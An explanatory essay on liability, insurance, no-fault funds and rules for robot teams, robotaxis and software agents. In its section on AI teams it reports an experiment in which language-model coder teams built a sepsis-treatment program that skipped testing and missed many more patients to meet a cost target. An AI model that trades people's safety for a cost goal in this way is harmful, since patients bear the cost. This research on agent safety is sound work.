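Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but there are almost none for humanoid robots. According to China Securities Journal's *人形机器人“上保险”* (2026), the state-owned insurer PICC instead starts from its records on industrial and service robots, then adjusts for how safe the new robot is, where it will work and what repairs cost. PICC assesses the decision software, the movement control and the body separately. A competitor, Ping An, includes a contract clause that lets it revise prices as actual losses come in.

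Old claims may be a poor guide to future ones in any case. Leikeji's *首笔理赔已到账！* (2026), a Chinese technology article, points out that a robot that stops at an obstacle this month may go around it after the next update. The article says PICC therefore also uses operating logs and fault records to adjust its rates, and charges more for the parts that change fastest.

How careful an insured operator stays depends largely on how closely its premium reflects its risk. If every warehouse pays the same premium, an operator gains little by keeping its robots' map current. The American insurer Lemonade comes closer to charging for actual risk. PYMNTS reports that it charges Tesla drivers about 50 per cent less for each mile driven with Full Self-Driving software switched on. An insurer could similarly charge a warehouse more for each hour that robots share an aisle with people.

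Robot teams create a further difficulty because their members can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $100,000 claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million, and will almost never have more than 20. Now suppose the only danger is a bad software update that makes all 1,000 robots fail at once, on average once a century. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but the whole $100 million falls due at the same time.

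Insurers can share a risk that is too big for one of them. According to *人保财险北京市分公司牵头落地北京智能机器人共保体全市首单* (阿尔法工场, 2026), a Beijing insurance pool for robots was set up because single insurers lacked the capacity, and PICC and two other companies issued its first policy in September 2026. But that policy covers breakdowns after the maker's warranty ends, not injuries.

#### What the policies leave out

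An online Chinese insurer has published the full terms of one robot policy, 众安在线's *具身智能机器人本体财产损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026). It covers damage to the robot itself, including damage from collisions, falls and the user's mistakes. It does not cover losses from:

- errors in design, manufacture or installation
- cyberattacks
- altered software or unauthorised parts
- missed maintenance checks that the maker requires
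- missing safety barriers that the law requires.

Coverage varies by insurer. CPIC's policy for robot parts, first sold to a maker of robotic hands, does cover faults in design and materials, as well as injuries to other people, according to the company's *中国太保产险首发具身智能机器人关键零部件保险* (2026).

Exclusions like these would defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance if insurers could use them against victims. A visitor under the rack cannot know whether the operator skipped a maintenance check. Someone would also have to establish the cause before anyone paid, which the proposal is meant to avoid. Yoav Levy makes this point in an interview with Hinton (2026), in *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*. A hacked robot, one with faulty software and one set up wrongly can all do the same damage, but each may fall under a different policy. Levy's company, Upstream, sells monitoring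 for connected machines that would tell these causes apart, so he has an interest in saying so, but the Chinese exclusions support his point.

Under a 2018 British Act, a self-driving car's insurer pays anyone injured in an accident that the car caused while driving itself, before anyone has to establish who was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. A similar rule for warehouses could require the operator's insurer to pay first for harm caused by any robot on the site, whichever company made it.

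The first reported insurance claim for a humanoid-type robot in China offers little guidance on injuries, because the payment was for damage to the robot. The robot, which belonged to a Shanghai rental platform, toppled over while in use, and the insurer PICC paid 5,976.87 yuan, or about $850. Legal Daily dates the payment to 17 April 2026, while Leikeji puts the fall in February and the payment a month later. Most of the rental companies that Legal Daily interviewed did not know how to buy such insurance, which is an argument for making it compulsory.

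### A no-fault fund

Even compulsory insurance does not help victims who cannot tell whose robot hit them, or who were hit by a robot whose operator was illegally uninsured. A compensation fund can pay in those cases too. The US National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began in 1988, is a useful precedent because it covers rare injuries from products that benefit most people. Congress created it after lawsuits had driven several vaccine makers out of the market.

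The US vaccine injury compensation programme is funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. Applicants do not have to prove that anyone was careless. An official table lists known injuries and how soon after vaccination they appear, and the programme presumes that the vaccine caused any injury that fits the table. Applicants with other injuries have to prove that the vaccine caused them. Compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000.

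By mid-2025, people had filed about 28,000 claims. The programme had accepted roughly 12,000, dismissed about 13,000 and paid out some $5 billion. Claimants do not have to prove fault, but the parties still argue about causation. About 60 per cent of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but the US Government Accountability Office found in 2014 that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years.

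Causation should be easier to establish for many robot accidents, because a fund could pay anyone hit by a robot or by something a robot knocked over, without determining whether A or B had pushed the rack. Causation would be much harder to establish for a patient who died after stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, since the patient might have died anyway.

If 100,000 robots each worked 5,000 hours a year, a levy of 2 cents an hour would raise $10 million, enough for ten injuries costing $1 million each. But a flat levy costs a careful operator as much as a reckless one. The fund could charge more to companies whose robots appear often in claims, although a small operator might go years without an accident through either care or luck. Regulators would probably have to do more of the work of keeping robots safe, as they do for vaccines.

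### Could the robots owe the money?

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics. It asked the Commission to consider several remedies, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

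More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter in 2018 against making robots legal persons. They argued that the idea rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. A robot with a status like a human being's would acquire human rights. Companies and trusts act through people, so they offer no precedent for a robot that is supposed to answer for itself.

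An expert group appointed by the Commission concluded in 2019 that legal personality was unnecessary, because existing people and organisations could and should answer for the harm. The Parliament also said in 2020 that AI systems should not have legal personality.

The best argument for giving a robot team legal personality is that the team could then hold money to compensate victims. This argument doesn't depend on whether robots can think, and it applies even though a robot team cannot deserve blame. Suppose the operator, the integrator and the two makers each had to pay $500,000 into a fund held by the warehouse team before it started work. A visitor with a $1 million claim would sue the team and collect from its $2 million without having to find out which robot pushed the rack. The four companies could argue about their shares afterwards. The arrangement would be most useful for a team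 whose members keep changing, such as the neighbourhood courier robots whose owners are hard to trace.

The danger is that the companies would owe nothing beyond what they had paid in. If the team held only $200,000, the visitor would lose $800,000 while the companies kept their profits. Taxi owners have used ordinary companies to limit their liability in this way. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man hit by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable. A company could similarly create a separate legal person for the robots in each aisle.

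It would also have less reason to take care, because an accident could never cost it more than its contribution. A legislature could require each team to hold enough money or insurance to cover the worst likely accident. But then that money or insurance would protect the victim, and the team's legal personality would add little except someone to sue.

The 2019 expert group suggested a simpler way to get that benefit. It proposed that companies that cooperate to supply parts of one technological unit should be jointly and severally liable if the victim can show that some part caused the harm in a way that makes its supplier liable, but cannot show which part. The victim would not have to identify the robot that caused the harm. This would not help if no company was liable in the first place, so it would have to be combined with one of the other proposals.

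### Payment without an explanation

Critics of all these schemes can point to the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where explosions in November 2010 killed 29 men. Since 1974 New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without proof of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. The families could receive payments without learning why the men had died. It took a royal commission to establish that the company had failed to act on repeated warnings about methane. Its 2012 report led to a new workplace safety regulator. In 2013, prosecutors dropped charges against the mine's former chief executive after an offer to pay the families and survivors NZ$3.41 million. The Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that this bargain was unlawful.

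A robot operator might likewise be glad to pay quickly if that ended questions about what went wrong. Victims who cannot sue also cannot get a court to make companies hand over their records. If a fund paid for every collision between A and B as a routine cost, nobody would have to find out why they kept colliding.

The counterargument is that lawsuits are an unreliable way to get an explanation. Many end in private settlements, and a company that fears a large award has a reason to keep quiet. The public learned what went wrong at Lake Eola mainly from the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not decide who should pay. US law bars the board's reports as evidence in claims for damages, to keep its investigations separate from those claims.

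Schemes that pay without proof of fault can also give companies new reasons to investigate. 众安在线's terms require a policyholder to submit operating logs and maintenance records with a claim, and allow the insurer to pursue whoever was responsible after it has paid. Guerra and colleagues expect makers to fit robots with recorders, because a maker that can prove the operator was careless does not have to pay. But such a maker would have the most reason to record the operator's mistakes, and an insurer may not share what it learns. Upstream did not answer when Hinton asked whether two insurers that had invested in it used its data to decide whom to cover.

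A public fund could do better, because it would receive claims from many sites. It could require operators to hand over their logs after every accident, and it could publish which models of robot kept colliding. The visitor could collect the money without waiting for the investigation, and another warehouse about to put A and B in the same aisle would be warned.

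## What rules are being written for robot teams and other autonomous agents?

A public fund could warn other warehouses only after someone had been injured. Governments and researchers are also writing rules that settle, before the machines start work, who must answer for any harm. Most of these rules deal with one company's machines at a time. That suits a robotaxi fleet better than a shared warehouse or pavement, where every operator may follow its own rules while nobody is responsible for how the different robots behave together.

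### Licences for driverless cars

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a self-driving car before it may use the roads, and a named company must take responsibility for how it drives. This "authorised self-driving entity" will usually be the car's maker or the developer of its software. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a stalled car. Prosecutors generally cannot charge the person in the driving seat for how the car drives itself, which protects the person most likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over.

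Either company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds something important. The Act also provides for independent inspectors, who investigate accidents to prevent more of them and leave blame to others. If cars from two companies responded wrongly to each other at a junction, the inspectors could examine both, even if each car had driven as its company promised. But the Act makes nobody responsible for testing the two companies' cars together beforehand.

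Most of the Act has not taken effect yet. The government aims to bring it into force in the second half of 2027, but it brought forward the permits for passenger services so that companies could run pilots from spring 2026.

California has rules for whole fleets. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send a notice to its manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. The law that allows these notices also lets emergency officials order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. The company must also staff an emergency phone line and equip each car so that firefighters or police beside it can talk to a remote worker.

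During the San Francisco power cut, such an order would have done little for cars already stuck at dark junctions, but it could have kept others from joining them. Because the order would not coordinate one company's cars with another's, two fleets that received it might both divert onto the same street.

### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act splits duties between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. For a warehouse robot, these would normally be the maker and the operator. If the system counts as high-risk, the provider must assess its dangers, test it and describe how it interacts with other AI systems. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with enough authority, and stop using the system if it becomes dangerous. A company that substantially modifies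 a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, so an integrator that rewrote part of a robot's software could become its provider.

The provider must also report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 if someone may have died as a result. A reasonable likelihood that its system was a cause is enough to require a report. Each maker in the warehouse case might blame the other's robot, but both should report under that standard. The authority might then be the first body able to compare their accounts of the accident.

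However, the EU has postponed these duties along with the logging articles, and few robot teams may ever come under them. Cars and drones have their own safety laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. Winfield and colleagues expected some swarms to count as high-risk, but they wrote before this year's amendments, which may also stop the Act from applying directly to warehouse robots. Software that assigns tasks to human workers based on their behaviour is still on the high-risk list, so a warehouse might have to apply the Act to the program that directs its staff but not to the one that directs its robots.

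### China after Wuhan

China was tightening its rules before Baidu's taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. In February, Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) described draft rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Under the draft, if the person does not respond, the car must move out of traffic and stop.

Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which do not rely on a person inside. A draft completed in June, which covers both levels, seems to fit the Wuhan stoppage closely. iFeng reports that the draft requires the car's own system to handle the situation sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and does not allow it to leave the problem to remote staff. Remote help was hard to get on the night of the stoppage. According to another iFeng article, one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly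 without getting through, and phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

Regulators approved China's final standard for autonomous driving in the summer. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, explains in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a Level 3 car in trouble should aim to stop safely at the roadside, clear of traffic. A Level 4 car must meet the stricter requirement of reaching a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. The system must also drive at least as safely as a competent, attentive person. The standard also covers remote assistance and becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). CNA's *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that cars must have an override that switches the system off.

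If every car in Wuhan had met this standard, fewer would probably have stopped in fast lanes. But a lay-by on an elevated road might hold three cars, so if 30 lost their connection nearby, there would be no room for the other 27. Xinhua's account mentions simulations, track tests and road tests for new systems, but no test in which a whole fleet loses its connection.

The government resumed granting permits about a year before the standard takes effect, although regulators can attach their own conditions to each one. It had suspended new permits after the stoppage but was granting them again by July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026). Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software, received a test licence in Shenzhen that month, according to *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026). In October the carmaker Xpeng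 won permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports.

The industry ministry plans a further standard on managing and exchanging data about safety incidents, according to a second Xinhua article. This could help with incidents involving two companies' cars if it lets the authorities compare the companies' data. The English *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* shows that a 2026 draft of the Road Traffic Safety Law also has a chapter on automated driving. A law of that kind is usually needed to decide who pays or faces punishment when a car fails to stop as a technical standard requires.

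### A scheme for governing swarms

The rules for driverless cars assume that a company can say how its vehicle will behave, which is harder with the emergent behaviour of a swarm. The governance scheme that Winfield and colleagues propose starts from the ten questions on Hunt and Hauert's checklist:

| Subject | About each robot | About the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | | Is this an ethical use of a swarm? |
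| Law | | Does it comply with the relevant laws? |
| Accountability | | Is there a way to analyse its failures? |
| User interaction | | Can users step in to prevent unwanted behaviour? |
| Physical harm | Can a robot injure people or animals, or damage the environment? | Can the emergent behaviour do so? |
| Unsafe behaviour | Can a robot's behaviour make the operation unsafe? | Can a failure of the emergent behaviour do so? |
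| Security | Can someone hack a robot? | Can someone subvert the emergent behaviour? |

Seven of the ten questions concern the whole swarm, so a company that had tested every robot separately would still have to answer most of them. Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to 100 small floating robots that look for pollution in a harbour. To let people step in, they suggest a stop message that spreads from robot to robot, after which the robots gather in one place for collection. However, a robot that has drifted out of range would miss the message.

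Winfield and colleagues combine the questions with British Standard 8611, a guide to assessing the ethical risks of robots. The standard defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, social or environmental well-being, and it lists 20 ethical hazards with advice on reducing each. A team of engineers and outsiders identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely each problem is, and proposes remedies. For a swarm, the team must do this once for the individual robot and again for the group.

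The neighbourhood courier robots show why both rounds are necessary. A single robot might trip someone, so it should be small and light, carry a bright flag, stop before a collision and make a sound when something is too close. A swarm might also gather on a road or outside a hospital entrance, and no change to a robot's weight or flag would prevent that. The designers would have to write control rules that keep the robots from bunching up. Winfield and colleagues rate both collisions and blocked routes as a medium risk and a lack of public trust as a high one. They suggest that communities help design, own and control the robots.

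The assessment is one step in a longer process. Before anyone designs the robots, a group that might include residents, lawyers, regulators and environmental campaigners considers the idea and can reject it. The designers then test the swarm in simulation and in trials with real robots, and the group reviews the risks again. Once the swarm is in use, a governance board with an independent chair can examine its data and order changes. The board monitors the swarm closely during a probationary period and reduces its oversight if little unexpected happens.

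After a serious accident, the operator may have to withdraw the whole swarm. The board appoints independent investigators to find out what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. The swarm may return only after the operator has carried out the investigators' recommendations, and it then goes back on probation.

This is the most complete answer so far to the question of who should look for harmful emergent behaviour. In the warehouse case, an assessment of the robots as a group would have had a fair chance of finding the danger, since it would have to cover what A and B do when they meet in a narrow aisle. But the scheme is voluntary, and Winfield and colleagues cite Thilo Hagendorff's complaint that companies face no consequences for ignoring ethical guidelines. A board has power over a company only if a law, licence or contract grants it. The investigators might also have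 to criticise the board that appointed them, for example for ending the probation too early.

The scheme also gives a swarm one board and one operations team. The courier robots belong to several communities, and if each community had its own board, every board might miss that robots from three neighbourhoods had blocked the same hospital entrance. The communities could set up a joint board, but they would have to agree to it before the robots started to exchange parcels.

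### Identity and permission for software agents

Companies that use AI agents face some of the same problems. Their agents may soon deal routinely with agents that belong to strangers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes controlled marketplaces for such agents. To enter one, an agent would need an unforgeable cryptographic identifier linked to its owner's verified legal identity. An agent created by other agents would need one too, so that somebody in the real world could always answer for it.

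Drones already have something similar. In the United States, most must broadcast an identification code and their position, and the aviation authority can match the code to the registered owner. A code like this would make it easier to trace the owner of a courier robot. It would have helped much less in the warehouse case, where everyone knew who owned the robots and the open question was who should have tested them together.

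Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatic circuit breakers that slow agents down, or pause nearly all of them, if the number of transactions suddenly surges. This idea transfers badly to robots because a paused taxi may be standing in a fast lane, whereas a paused program usually does little harm. A circuit breaker for robots would need information about where each one could safely stop.

Signed delegation records what an agent may do and who allowed it. Suppose an operator signs a digital statement that robot A may carry shelves in aisles 1 to 20 until 6 p.m. Robot A could pass on part of this permission to a helper, such as aisles 5 to 8 until 5 p.m., but never more than it had. An automatic door would check every signature in the chain before opening. After an accident, an investigator could trace the chain back to the person who authorised the robot.

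If the operator had issued these permissions from its outdated map, A and B would have had valid permission to enter the closed aisle. To limit such mistakes, the operator could make each permission expire after a minute unless the system checked it against the latest map and renewed it. But then every robot would lose its permission at once if the connection failed, which could cause a smaller failure like the one in Wuhan.

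Governments have so far mostly offered guidance on agents. In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for companies that deploy agents. It recommends limiting in advance what an agent can do, making particular people accountable for it, adding technical controls, and helping users to act responsibly. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for agents in February, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and control what they may do. Both countries' efforts are voluntary and concern software. Singapore's framework mainly covers how a company should organise its own agents, and does not settle who should act when a problem arises between two companies.

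Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, deal with that question directly. Their analysis for the Australian government distinguishes three situations by how much authority the agents' owners have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can change the whole system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations work in a shared environment and accept common rules, but each controls only its own agents.
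- In an open environment, agents meet strangers, and no central authority governs them all.

The same division fits robots well. Amazon's warehouses come under singular governance. A hospital where a delivery company and a cleaning company each run robots could be federated if both companies signed the hospital's rules. A public pavement with courier robots from anywhere is close to an open environment. In the warehouse case, one operator ran both robots, so the governance looks singular, but that operator could not rewrite either maker's software. It would be useful to ask who can change the robots as well as who runs them.

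At each step from singular to open, a company can do less by itself to prevent failures. Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and where nobody can, but they deliberately do not recommend particular laws. The connected agents they study are still rare in practice. The companies they consulted in 2026 seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, let alone to another company's agents.

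### Agents that give accounts of themselves

An identifier can lead an investigator to an agent's owner, but the owner may not know why the agent acted as it did. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) proposes that agents take part in the accountability process. An agent would give an account of what it did, answer questions about it, and accept a judgment that might require it to change. It would also have to choose in advance which information to keep in case someone later demanded an account.

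Their invented example is an earthquake relief mission with robots and drones from several countries. A supply robot gives way to a rescue robot on a narrow route and takes a detour that should delay it by an hour. An obstacle that is not on its map then delays it several more hours, and the condition of injured people waiting for the supplies gets much worse.

The human supervisor questions the robots. The supply robot explains that the rescue robot was in its way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent mission. The supply robot had not requested a new aerial survey before its detour because a rule allowed this only if its map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The supervisor cuts the limit to one hour and orders the drones to survey more often for a week, which means postponing their maintenance.

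The next day a drone, probably from a warm country, falls from the sky because its battery check did not allow for cold weather. A few days later several more drones stop working because of the postponed maintenance. The supervisor's own superior now asks for an account, and finds that the supervisor had not consulted a technician. From then on, anyone who wants to reduce maintenance must consult one.

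The example is a good one because the people have to answer too, and because the remedy for the first failure causes the third. It also shows the advantage of asking questions over reading logs. A log might record the detour, but the supervisor needed to know which rule had prevented a survey. The robots' accounts are evidence that helps people find and correct the fault, but none of this makes the robots blameworthy.

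Whether real robots could give such accounts depends on how they work. A robot that follows written rules can report which one it applied, but one that has learned its behaviour may have no such rule to report. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards may sound convincing and still be wrong, so investigators would have to check it against the logs.

Cranefield and Oren want their approach to work among agents from different organisations. In the example, though, one supervisor can question any robot, whichever country sent it, and change the rules for all of them. The example depends heavily on that authority. If each country had kept control of its own machines, the supervisor might have had to negotiate the one-hour limit with every government while people waited for supplies.

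### Does somebody have to be in charge of safety?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on what happens when nobody has that job. It compared single software agents with teams that ran on the same language model. Each team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which did one part each and could not message one another.

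In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95 per cent of cases, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to $1,445 even if it treated nobody without sepsis. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

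Teams tended to make worse choices than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from a single agent's behaviour or from the same team's results on another task.

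Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work either. The best single remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The best results came when the manager also gave every coder a written statement of the safety requirements.

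The likely reason is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams less often ran the finished program on real data, so they noticed fewer dangers, and they less often fixed the ones they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues calculated how much of each set-up's advantage over an ordinary team disappears after allowing for these three differences:

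| Set-up | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

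The three differences account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. They explain almost none of the document's effect, which probably came from making each coder more cautious in its own part. This statistical link does not prove that the missing tests caused the harm. The link was also weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

#### What may not carry over to robots

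All the models came from one company, Anthropic, and the agents wrote software and business proposals. Today's warehouse robots cannot detect that another robot's route is unsafe unless an engineer has given them a way to do so. They do not detect a danger and then ignore it because it is someone else's job. The safety lead could rewrite anything in a shared folder, whereas no robot, and usually no integrator, may rewrite another maker's code. A coder can run a faulty program repeatedly without hurting anyone, while a test with real racks takes time, space and money.

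The result probably carries over better to the people around the robots. Two makers and an integrator who each test their own part, and leave somebody else to check the finished system, are acting much like the eight coders. Lawmakers would be unwise to base a law on experiments with language models, but the experiments support what accident investigators have long recommended for people, which is to give one party the job of checking the whole system and the power to fix it. The experiments do not show how to choose that party among competing companies, because all nine agents in a team worked for the same imaginary employer.

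### When several operators share one space

Older safety laws do deal with shared spaces. Since 1989, European law has required employers who share a workplace to cooperate on safety, coordinate their precautions and inform one another of risks. If robot A had belonged to a logistics company and robot B to a cleaning contractor, the two companies would have had to discuss how their robots might endanger each other's staff. European law also requires the client or project supervisor to appoint a safety coordinator for any construction site with more than one contractor. A warehouse with robots from several operators could have a coordinator too, and the site owner would be an obvious party to appoint one.

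Since January 2023, European Union rules have applied to drones in busy airspace that countries may designate as "U-space". An operator there must get each flight authorised by a service provider, which checks the plan against flights already authorised. If two requests of equal priority conflict, the one received first takes precedence. This rule works even between companies that have never communicated, and the robots at the fire exit had no equivalent.

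Reserving airspace works best for drones whose routes are known in advance. The operator of a swarm that chooses its routes in flight cannot file an exact plan, but could reserve a whole block of airspace for an hour and keep everyone else out. The swarm could still fail inside the block, but only one operator would have to answer for it. A warehouse could reserve aisles in the same way. On a pavement, reservations would have to work around pedestrians, whose routes are not known in advance. A city would also first have to decide who should run the booking service and answer for its mistakes.
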